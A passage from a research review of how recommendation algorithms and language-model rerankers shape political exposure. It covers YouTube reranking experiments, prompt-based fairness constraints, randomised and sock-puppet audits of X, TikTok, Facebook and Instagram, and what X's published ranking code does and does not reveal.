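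The order of the candidates in the prompt could also affect the results of both experiments. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found that language models may rank the same candidates differently when that order changes. A random order mostly adds noise, but listing videos in YouTube's order could pull the new ranking towards YouTube's and make the language model's effect look smaller. Neither study reports repeating its rankings with the candidates in a different order.

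### Topic or politics?

In real histories, topic and politics are hard to separate. A person who has watched ten conservative videos about immigration may want more about immigration, more from conservatives, or both, so the team built artificial histories and candidate lists in two ways.

The first test compared the effects of topic and political leaning on the ranking. Each history contained videos on one topic from one political extreme. Some candidates covered the same topic from the opposite extreme, and others covered different topics from the same extreme. For example, after a history of far-right videos about abortion, the candidates were far-left videos about abortion and far-right videos about immigration or elections.

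For abortion and immigration, the language models put videos from the opposing side near the top because those videos were on the right topic. Their topic AUC was between 0.71 and 1.00, and their congenial AUC was between 0.27 and 0.42.

For elections, the language models' topic AUC fell to between 0.33 and 0.63, and their congenial AUC rose to between 0.46 and 0.66. Ghasemian and colleagues attribute this to a weaker topical signal, since videos about elections also discuss the economy, abortion and immigration. That explanation seems incomplete, because the text still contained enough signal for the embedding reranker to place election videos near the top, with a topic AUC of 0.88 to 0.92.

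The second test kept the topic constant and varied only the politics of the candidates. All the rankers favoured videos from the same political side as the history. After far-right histories about immigration, far-right candidates had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89 under the language models. After far-left histories, far-left candidates had an AUC of 0.63 to 0.84 across the three topics, while far-right candidates had an AUC of 0.22 to 0.45. The embedding reranker had a similar but weaker tendency.

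This is the best evidence in either experiment that a language model can polarise exposure. Given the same candidate videos, the model produces lists that lean in opposite directions for people with opposite histories. The effect on a real feed would depend on the candidates. If they include many videos on the viewer's usual topic, politics will largely determine which of those come first, but if they include only a few, the viewer may get the other side's videos on that topic.

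In some cases, the rankers favoured videos more extreme than those in the viewing history. After moderately right-leaning histories about immigration or elections, they ranked far-right videos above moderately right-leaning ones. For abortion, they ranked the moderately right-leaning videos higher. If a viewer watched the top-ranked videos about immigration, their history would lean further right, and the next ranking could lean further right still. The experiment did not test for this self-reinforcing exposure, because it ranked each list only once and did not update any histories. Real viewers might also skip the more extreme videos.

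In an earlier abstract, Ghasemian and colleagues concluded from the artificial histories that language models rerank by statistical regularities in language, not by understanding ideology. Their revised paper concludes only that the rankers have no fixed preference between topic and politics. The later conclusion is better supported, because the order of a list is weak evidence about how a model represents ideology.

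### What the constrained prompt changed

The constrained prompt contains instructions to include "ideologically diverse viewpoints" where possible and not to promote videos that are conspiratorial, extremist or widely known to contain misinformation. The model's weights and the candidates stay the same.

The extra instructions lowered problematic AUC below YouTube's level under all three models, to between 0.24 and 0.43. In the top five places, the weighted share of problematic videos fell to between 10% and 15%, compared with 20% under YouTube's order. The carry-over of problematic videos from history to recommendations also weakened, though for Qwen3.8 the confidence interval is consistent with no change.

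The prompt was less successful at increasing diversity. It reversed the narrowing that the plain prompt caused, but none of the three models produced a top ten with a clearly wider political range than YouTube's. Congenial AUC fell to between 0.41 and 0.46, so in right-leaning sessions the models now tended to rank right-leaning videos below others. This may be a side effect of demoting problematic videos, most of which leaned right. The prompt combines the two instructions, so their effects cannot be separated without testing each alone.

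The constraints also made the rankings less relevant. Compared with the plain prompt, next-video AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.09 and topic AUC by 0.03 to 0.06. Ghasemian and colleagues emphasise that the constrained rankings were still at least as relevant as YouTube's, but this is a low standard because YouTube's order scored about 0.5 on both measures, the same as a random order would.

YouTube's order did much better when it was tested against the video the person actually watched next. That video was among the 30 candidates in only 106 sessions, from 18 people. In those sessions, the AUC for the watched video was 0.70 under YouTube's order, 0.72 under the plain prompt and 0.59 under the constrained one. By this measure, the constraints made the ranking less relevant than YouTube's. However, the sample is small, the confidence intervals overlap, and the test favours YouTube because the video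 had to be one that YouTube was still recommending during the replay. How much relevance the constraints lose compared with YouTube's order therefore remains uncertain.

The model may also demote the wrong videos, since even the study's human judges often disagreed and a reranker works from only a short summary. Creators whose videos it wrongly demotes would have no easy way to find out. The study measures how far labelled videos fell, but not how often the prompt demoted legitimate ones.

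### How reliable are instructions as a remedy?

Instructions are an attractive remedy because a platform can change them without retraining anything. *Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by Re-ranking with Large Language Models* (Carraro, 2024) tested whether prompts could make language models diversify a list, and compared the results with random and traditional reranking. The models had some understanding of diversity, and the paper predicted that they would soon become more competitive. Later studies found that the effects of such instructions vary widely and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

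In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) had three small language models recommend jobs and news. They first asked for recommendations for "this user", then replaced those words with a pronoun or a role such as "a senior citizen". They measured how much each replacement changed the list, and counted it as unfairness when the list changed more for some groups than for others. They then added three different instructions to be fair.

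In the best case, an instruction reduced this unfairness by 74%, when Llama 3.1 8B recommended jobs to different age groups. But when Gemma 2 9B recommended jobs, each of the three instructions nearly tripled the gap between genders, from 0.061 to between 0.167 and 0.180. Results for news were mixed. In some cases, the instructions made the models over-adjust and recommend mainly news about women to a user whom the prompt called "her".

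The measure can also miss differences between groups, because the unfairness is zero if every group's list differs completely from the neutral list. Rotar and colleagues found something close to this for news and age. Mentioning any age-related role changed nearly everything the model recommended, so the scores looked fair even though the groups could have received very different news.

A more elaborate method may not work better than a simple instruction. FACTER (Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025) monitors recommendations for bias and adds rules to the prompt as it finds violations. If it repeatedly flags romance films recommended to women, for example, it adds an instruction to avoid that pairing. *Reproducing FACTER* (Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on films with three open models. When the models ranked a fixed set of 40 candidates, a single unchanging instruction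 to be fair made recommendations about as similar between groups as FACTER did.

FACTER reduced the number of violations, but partly because of how it counts them. A recommendation is a violation if its bias score exceeds a threshold, and each violation raises the threshold, so the count can fall even if the recommendations stay the same. With a fixed threshold, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues found no consistent reduction, and broader fairness measures did not consistently improve either. A platform that reported only its falling number of violations could mislead people about its feed.

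These studies used much smaller models than GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8, which may follow instructions better. In the YouTube experiment, the constrained prompt reduced problematic AUC far more with those two models than with GPT-4o-mini. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, describes prompting as brittle because its effect depends on the model's reasoning ability and the complexity of the subject. A platform would therefore need to retest an instruction whenever it changed the model.

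An alternative is to separate the language model's judgement from the ranking rule. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels the values that each post expresses. A formula then ranks the posts using weights that set how much to promote or demote each value. Users can set the weights themselves, or the system can learn them. Wrong labels would still distort the feed, but people could inspect and change the weights that determine the trade-off between values. A prompt that asks for diverse viewpoints "whenever possible" leaves that trade-off to the model, so it can change with the next version.

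## Audits and experiments on live feeds

Experiments and audits on real platforms show what people receive, which simulations and controlled tests cannot. Most of this research uses data from 2020 to 2024, and none of the platforms' own rankers is known to have used a language model at the time. The studies are therefore evidence about feedback loops in general and a baseline for later feeds. The clearest evidence of self-reinforcing exposure comes from a randomised experiment on X, in which people followed accounts that the algorithm had shown them and kept seeing those accounts' posts even without the algorithm.

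### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. The "Following" feed showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. In the "For you" feed, an algorithm selected and ordered posts, including some from accounts the person did not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation, which they report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Ranking code that X had published a few months before the experiment predicted engagement, such as likes and replies, and did not use a language model.

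The polling firm YouGov recruited active US users. The team surveyed them, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. A second survey, which 4,965 people completed, measured their political attitudes. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 3,759 of these people had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 1,206 had chosen the chronological one. The team could therefore separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

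To see what the algorithm changed, the team asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Several hundred did. The language model Llama 3 labelled the posts but had no part in ranking them.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
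| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The largest change was in posts from news outlets, which the algorithm cut by more than half. It also favoured posts that were already popular. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

These changes did not clearly polarise exposure. The conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the algorithmic one among Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and Independents. The gap between the two groups narrowed slightly, from 47.0 to 44.9 percentage points. For posts by political activists, however, the algorithm favoured each group's own side more strongly.

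### Changes in opinion

People who turned the algorithm on became somewhat more conservative on several current issues. The table shows averages for all four groups at the end of the experiment.

| | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities typical of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
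| Held a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

On all three measures, people who turned the algorithm on ended up close to those who had used it all along, and people who turned it off also remained close to that group. A lasting effect of first exposure would produce this pattern. But only comparisons between people who started on the same feed are randomised, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average.

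Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Turning it off moved them 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, indistinguishable from no effect. This second estimate is about 2.9 standard errors from an exact reversal of the first, so chance is unlikely to explain the asymmetry. A small sample is also an unlikely explanation, since about three times as many people took part in the comparison for turning the algorithm off.

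Neither change affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the opposing party. The shift in opinions appeared among Republicans and Independents but not among Democrats. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably, but if it is real, the algorithm moved the two groups' policy views further apart without making them dislike each other more.

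### The follow list as a feedback loop

Gauthier and colleagues also found evidence of a feedback loop through the accounts that people follow. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of people who turned the algorithm on were following at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. The increase was largest for conservative activists' accounts. Turning the algorithm on had no significant effect on whether people followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

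The team then compared the two groups' chronological feeds. These feeds contain only posts from followed accounts, so the ranker cannot have selected the posts. Among people who had been assigned to the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 60%, and the share from conservative activists was 6.1 points higher. The groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

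This is direct evidence of self-reinforcing exposure. The algorithm shows someone an activist's post, the person follows the activist, and the activist's later posts then appear in either feed. In most of the simulations described earlier, recommendations affect later exposure through retraining or recent clicks. On X, the recommendations' effect persists through the list of accounts a person follows, so freezing or even removing the ranker would not undo it.

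The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and perhaps 150 of them had started on the chronological feed. The confidence interval for the 9.0-point difference runs from 2.6 to 15.5. The upper part of that range seems implausible because the share of people following any conservative account rose by less than four points, although people who already followed such accounts may have added more. The experiment also measured only one round of the loop, so it cannot show whether the conservative share would keep growing or level off.

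The follow list may also explain why opinions did not return to their earlier level, but the evidence for this is weaker. People who turned the algorithm off saw more posts from news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, while the share of conservative posts barely changed. Their opinions could have persisted because they continued to see the same activists, or because people tend to keep their opinions. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the team could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. A future experiment could separate these explanations by turning the algorithm off and hiding the accounts people followed because of it.

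### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In the best-known experiments on feed algorithms, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that this changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments on Facebook, which reduced content from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, also found no effect on attitudes. These experiments took place before platforms began building large language models into recommenders.

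These results conflict with the X results less than they seem to. The Meta experiment only turned the algorithm off, and turning it off had no effect in the X experiment either. Many Facebook users had seen algorithmic feeds for years by 2020, so any effect on whom they followed or what they believed could already have happened.

Length alone cannot explain the difference between the experiments, because the shorter one found the effect. Exposure before the experiment may matter more, and the choice of outcome probably matters too. Both experiments found no change in affective polarisation, while the changes on X concerned policy priorities and current events, on which people may be easier to persuade. X is also more political than most platforms, and its algorithm favoured one side, so the same experiment elsewhere might find no shift or a shift in the other direction.

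Facebook's algorithm was also unusual for part of the experiment, because the company made temporary emergency changes after the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues did not account for these changes, which affected the algorithmic feed shown to the comparison group. This weakens the experiment as evidence about Facebook's normal algorithm, but does not show that the normal one would have changed attitudes.

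*STUDY: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (AdNews, 2026) describes a newer experiment on the same platforms that also found no effect. More than 15,000 users saw about 70% less content from untrustworthy sources for three months. Their beliefs about false claims, trust in mainstream media and political attitudes did not measurably change, even among those who had previously seen the most misinformation. This experiment also reduced exposure among people who had already seen such content. The result is therefore consistent with early exposure having lasting effects, but equally consistent with the simpler idea that such content changes few minds.

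People who leave a platform stop seeing the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm's recommendations. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. That supports their explanation, though people who leave Facebook also lose everything else on it and spend the time on other things.

Experiments that target hostile posts instead of the whole feed can change affective polarisation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds for ten days in 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down. People felt warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw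 more. Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, so opposing effects could cancel out.

Of these experiments, this one also comes closest to testing a language model as a ranker on a live feed. But the model only labelled posts that X had already selected, and the researchers decided how to use the labels. The experiment was too short to show how such a ranker would affect exposure over many cycles.

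### YouTube

Findings about YouTube have changed over time, partly because the platform itself has changed. Early audits found that recommendations often led from milder "alt-lite" channels to more extreme "alt-right" ones. According to *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a review of how AI might contribute to radicalisation, some later evidence suggests that changes to the algorithm around 2019 shifted traffic towards mainstream media.

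Later studies found weaker effects. In late 2020, Brown and colleagues had real users click through chains of recommendations, and found only a mild separation between what liberals and conservatives were recommended. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used viewing histories from 2021 and 2022 to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of users' choices. They had automated accounts watch the same videos as a real person, then follow YouTube's recommendations instead. After the switch, the accounts generally watched less partisan material than the person did, especially when the person had watched a lot of it.

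Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites another study in which only 0.4% of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. Most of those recommendations could still go to a small group of people who already watch extremist videos. Even so, these studies suggest that YouTube's users did more than its algorithm to narrow their political viewing in this period. The findings do not apply to reranking YouTube's candidates with a language model, which made lists narrower in the experiment by Ghasemian and colleagues.

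### Automated accounts on X

Researchers who cannot change a platform's algorithm can create accounts, often called sock puppets, and record what the algorithm shows them. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 sock puppets on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, before X replaced its ranking system. The language model in this study, OpenAI's GPT-4o, controlled the accounts and did not rank the posts.

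The team wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political types, and gave each one to 80 accounts. Every account began by choosing whom to follow from X's page of suggestions. It then held eight sessions a day, four on each feed. For every post, GPT-4o decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The team compared the feeds with an amplification ratio:

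Amplification = (share of posts in For You / share of posts in Following − 1) × 100%

Right-leaning posts, for example, made up 14.9% of the Following feed and about 18.4% of the For You feed, an amplification of 23.3%.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
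| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |

*The confidence interval includes zero.

The team counted a post as polarising only if it set social groups against each other in a moral conflict, so their measure is better evidence about divisive content than the classifier score Pagan and colleagues used.

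The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts about equally for both groups of accounts, which is a general tilt rather than personalisation towards each group's existing beliefs. The amplification was close to the 20% that Gauthier and colleagues found for conservative posts among real users in 2023. Exposure became more one-sided only for right-leaning accounts, which also received fewer left-leaning posts.

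The accounts had chosen whom to follow from X's own suggestions, so their Following feed is not a neutral baseline. In that feed, right-leaning posts were more than twice as common as left-leaning ones, whereas the chronological feeds of real users in 2023 had more than twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. This difference could reflect X's suggestions, the election, different methods of labelling or who took part, since 46% of the human participants identified as Democrats and 21% as Republicans. The difference is therefore poor evidence that X as a whole moved to the right.

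The design is better suited to testing how X responds to personal characteristics. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, but some showed a different age, gender or location. None of these differences had a consistent effect across personas. Within individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. These effects went in different directions, so an audit that reported only averages across personas would miss them.

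### Automated accounts on TikTok

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found a wider separation between partisan accounts in data collected from 30 April to 11 November 2024. TikTok does not publish its ranker, so it is unclear whether or how it used language models. TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so users have less control than on X or YouTube.

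Each week, the team created 21 accounts on separate phones with simulated locations in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from creators aligned with one party, then six days watching what TikTok recommended. Some accounts in Georgia skipped the partisan videos and served as a neutral comparison. The 323 successful runs, out of 567, produced about 284,000 recommendations. Three language models classified the videos from their transcripts, which were available for only 23% of the unique videos.

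Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that agreed with their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Attacks explained most of this difference. Of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, 14.2% attacked Democrats, while 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts attacked Republicans. The two groups saw videos praising the other party about equally often.

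The team also tested whether popularity could explain the imbalance. They built 48 models that recommended videos using only public metrics such as likes, comments and follower counts. These predicted a much smaller Republican advantage, but they could not include signals that only TikTok has. The starting videos also differed between the parties. Of the 12 Democratic creators, 8 were office holders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators. This difference could explain part of the imbalance if TikTok treats viewers of politicians differently from viewers of independent creators.

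Over the 27 weeks, Democratic and Republican accounts received increasingly different recommendations. This shows polarised exposure but not that the exposure reinforced itself, because every account was new and lasted only a week. The difference grew from one set of accounts to the next, not within any one account's history. It could reflect more partisan videos as the election approached, or a change in TikTok's algorithm. Within individual runs, the share of political videos jumped after the partisan viewing and then declined over six days of recommendations, although it stayed above that of neutral accounts.

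*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that an earlier audit of YouTube by the same researchers, published in 2023, found a left-leaning skew in its US political recommendations. Recommendation algorithms therefore do not all favour the same side, and a skew found on one platform is a poor guide to the skew on another.

### What automated accounts cannot show

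Automated accounts can show how a platform responds to a particular pattern of behaviour, but not how common that behaviour is or how the resulting feed affects a person. An account has no political opinions to change, and Morosini and colleagues kept each persona fixed throughout. If repeated exposure gradually changes what people like, as many of the mathematical models assume, an audit with fixed personas will miss that part of the loop.

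Like RecLoop's simulated shoppers, the accounts on X may have engaged too readily, because the prompt told GPT-4o to react to at least one post in every five. X's algorithm would then have learned from the excess reactions. This affects the comparison between ages or locations less, because the same errors affect all versions of a persona.

New accounts also lack years of follows, friendships and viewing history. In the X experiment with real users, exposure had its most lasting effect on the follow list. An audit of new accounts can show how such a list begins to form, but not how an established one limits or strengthens the algorithm's influence. Ibrahim and colleagues partly addressed this gap with a survey of 1,008 TikTok users, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more content from their own side. But people's impressions of their feeds are weak evidence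 of what the feeds contained, and the sample did not represent the US population.

### What X learns from replies

Exposure can reinforce itself even when people dislike what they see. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 US X users in September and October 2024, also before X changed its ranking system. They asked the users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, then used a language model to label the values each post expressed.

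The team measured alignment as a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm favoured among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own. The table compares this with the posts that people chose to engage with.

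| Alignment with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts people liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts people reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts people replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People often reply to a post to argue with it. Only 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies, but the code that X published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a person's last 1,000 actions were 68 replies and 932 likes. At the maximum weight, the replies would make up about two thirds of the weighted total. Someone who argues with a few posts could then receive many more like them.

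The study did not test this loop causally. Its 961 labelled actions from 149 people imply only about 65 replies, too few to establish a difference between Democrats and Republicans with much confidence. The mismatch between people's values and what the algorithm favoured is better supported. A second, preregistered study found it again for Democrats, but found a slight positive correlation for Republicans.

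Better evidence for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that he confirmed angry replies had caused people to see more of the same content. He said that X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and that this had reduced "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. X has not published data that would let others check the size of the reduction.

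A user's own replies cannot fully explain the hostile content they see on X. The automated accounts run by Morosini and colleagues could read replies but not write them, yet the left-leaning ones still received 80% more toxic posts in the For You feed. The algorithm may have learned from other people's replies or from the posts' general popularity.

Feedback of this kind would be hard to detect with measures of narrowing. A Democrat who argues with conservatives may receive more conservative posts, which makes the feed politically broader. The feed would then score better on a measure that rewards variety, even though the person is seeing more and more posts they object to.

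In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's algorithm in early 2023. The algorithm amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced hostile content but risked reinforcing echo chambers, because people tended to prefer posts from their own side.

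### Effects on what people produce

A ranker can also change the supply of posts that everyone's feed draws on. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking by engagement rewards some messages, so people learn which kinds of post spread and make more of them, and that over time even someone with a chronological feed sees the result. This would be an ecosystem-level risk even if no feed changed its reader's opinions.

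Most of the experiments above could not detect such an effect. They assigned different feeds to different readers, but all the readers drew on the same supply of posts. If years of ranking had made political posts angrier, they would be angrier in both the algorithmic and the chronological feeds, so comparing the two would not reveal the change. The null results from Facebook and Instagram are therefore weak evidence against Clementson's argument.

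There is good evidence that platforms reward some producers over others. On X, turning the algorithm on gave conservative activists new followers, a benefit that outlasts any single post, while news outlets lost more than half their share of the feed. Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025) studied 51,680 political TikTok videos in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* and found that toxic and partisan ones attracted more engagement.

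A video can get more likes because the algorithm shows it to more people. Ibrahim and colleagues found that videos attacking a party had more views and likes than videos supporting one, but engagement per view was similar, and supportive videos got more comments per view. Viewers may therefore be less keen on attacks than the totals suggest, but a creator who looks only at total likes still has an incentive to post them.

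There is less evidence that producers respond to these rewards. The best comes from *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later, and small experiments with a simulated social network produced the same result. This supports the part of Clementson's argument about learning, but the tweet data cannot separate the effect of ranking on this feedback from the effect of the audience's tastes.

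A platform could test the whole argument by randomly reducing the reach of some creators' angry posts and comparing what those creators post over the following months with what other creators post. The experiment would have to run long enough to include people who stop posting and newcomers who replace them, because ranking can change what gets posted by changing who posts, even if no individual creator adapts.

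## What platforms disclose and what regulators ask for

X has published parts of its recommender. When it released new code in January 2026, no other major social network had done the same. The code shows several ways exposure on X could reinforce itself, but not how strong these effects are or whether different groups see increasingly different posts. Finding that out would require the trained model and records of what people saw. EU law requires X and other very large platforms to assess the risks from their recommenders, but it sets no numerical limit on how narrow or polarised exposure can become.

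### How X's new ranker works

In late 2025, X announced a move to ranking based on Grok, the language model of its parent company xAI. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the documentation that accompanies the code, describes the process as it stood in May. The system first collects a user's recent engagement and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidates from those accounts, and from elsewhere on X by finding posts whose embeddings are close to the user's. After filtering these, a transformer called Phoenix estimates how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, follow its author, mute its author and so on. The score is a weighted sum:

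score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Suppose a calm post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, while a provocative one has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If replies and likes have equal weight, the calm post scores higher, 0.105 to 0.05. If a reply has 27 times the weight of a like, as a plain reply did in the 2023 code, the provocative post scores higher, 0.83 to 0.235. X left these weights out of the January release "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

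The term "Grok-based" can mislead because, although X took the ranker's transformer architecture from Grok-1, an older xAI model, *Phoenix* (2026), the ranker's documentation, describes custom input embeddings in place of ordinary text input. The system finds these embeddings with hash functions, which typically convert an ID number into positions in a table of learned vectors. In this design, Phoenix learns from who engaged with what and does not use a post's text. The finding that language models favour certain posts when they rank by text therefore doesn't apply to Phoenix.

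Other parts of the system do read posts. Grox, a service that X added to the public code in May, sorts posts into categories, detects spam and enforces X's rules. It can affect exposure by removing a post before anyone sees it. Grox also produces embeddings, but X has not documented whether Phoenix uses them.

### Feedback loops in the code

Phoenix predicts several actions, including whether a user will follow a post's author. If X gives this action a positive weight, the ranker favours posts that are likely to lead the user to follow a new account, whose posts then become candidates for later feeds. In the 2023 experiment on X, exposure persisted through the follow list even in the chronological feed. The new code therefore contains a plausible mechanism for self-reinforcing exposure, although the experiment measured the mechanism's effect under an older ranker.

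The filters remove posts the user has already seen and, as Engadget notes, posts more than a day old, so a single post cannot dominate someone's feed for weeks. Any reinforcement has to work through authors or subjects. The system lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, but none of the scoring steps in the May documentation does the same for subjects or viewpoints.

Phoenix also scores each candidate without considering the others. It gives a tenth post about a rail strike the same score as it would if the other nine were about gardening, so ten authors could fill a feed with one subject. This might be rare if most people engage with many subjects. Users can also counter it by muting authors or marking posts as uninteresting, which lowers the scores of posts that the model predicts they will reject.

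Some readers have drawn firmer conclusions than the code supports. PPC Land, a marketing news site, repeats a claim that posts must attract engagement within their first 30 minutes to reach a wide audience, but X's documentation contains no such rule. The site also points out that Phoenix does not predict clicks on outside links, and argues that this lowers the scores of posts containing them. If so, news outlets would lose exposure. The argument is reasonable, but testing it would require comparing how often X showed similar posts with and without links.

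### Why the code cannot settle the question

A rule that favoured a particular author could appear as a readable line of code in older recommenders, but in Phoenix such a preference would be spread across the model's trained parameters. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Hans-Bredow-Institut (Leibniz-HBI) in Hamburg, made this point in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a week after the January release. He concluded that the new code was less transparent than it appeared.

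Reading a recommender's code does not show whether it will separate Democrats from Republicans, because that also depends on the training data. If both groups engage mostly with local news in that data, the model would probably give them similar feeds. If each group engages only with posts from its own side, a model trained with the same code would probably give them different feeds.

Wiedemann also suggests that X's model has learned to favour populist and right-wing posts because anger attracts replies and likes. Audits of X's earlier algorithm make this plausible, but it cannot be confirmed from the January release because, as he notes, any such preference would be in parameters that X did not publish.

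The trained parameters would not be enough to calculate exposure either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* examines a rule in the 2023 code that multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Their reach could have increased by less or more than that. If a post's score doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and the last post to make the feed scores 0.5, the boosted post still doesn't appear. If the last post scores 0.3, the boosted post appears, and people's reactions to it affect later scores. A researcher working from the code would therefore also need users' histories and the competing posts. A record of what X displayed would show exposure more directly.

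### What X has released since January

Elon Musk, X's owner, promised a new release every four weeks, but the next large update came on 15 May, nearly four months later. According to Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, the update changed 187 files and made the code runnable for the first time. X added a small trained version of Phoenix with two transformer layers. Researchers can use it to study how the parts fit together, but its rankings are weak evidence of the live model's rankings.

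| Release | Main additions | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Code for finding, ranking and filtering posts | Scoring weights, trained model, training data |
| May 2026 | Small demonstration model, Grox, advertising code | Scoring weights, live model, training data |
| August 2026 | Scoring weights, model configuration, more filter code | Live model's trained parameters, exposure records |

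The August release was much larger. X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, said that people could run the ranker and scoring system outside the company, according to a TechCrunch report that appears in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, lists Phoenix's live parameters, Grox's prompts and the code that builds users' action histories among the parts that X withheld. Both accounts can be true if outsiders run the ranker with different parameters.

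Publishing the scoring weights still helps researchers, who can now see how much weight X gives a reply compared with a like and test how changing that ratio would reorder posts. The results would depend on predicted probabilities, though, which researchers would have to get from the demonstration model or make up.

X also introduced a tool that lets some users download the labels X has applied to their account and posts over the past month. According to Social Media Today, the company said it wanted people to find out "whether a platform is limiting their reach". The tool could help an author who suspects that X is hiding their posts, but it does not show which groups see those posts, so it cannot be used to detect polarised exposure.

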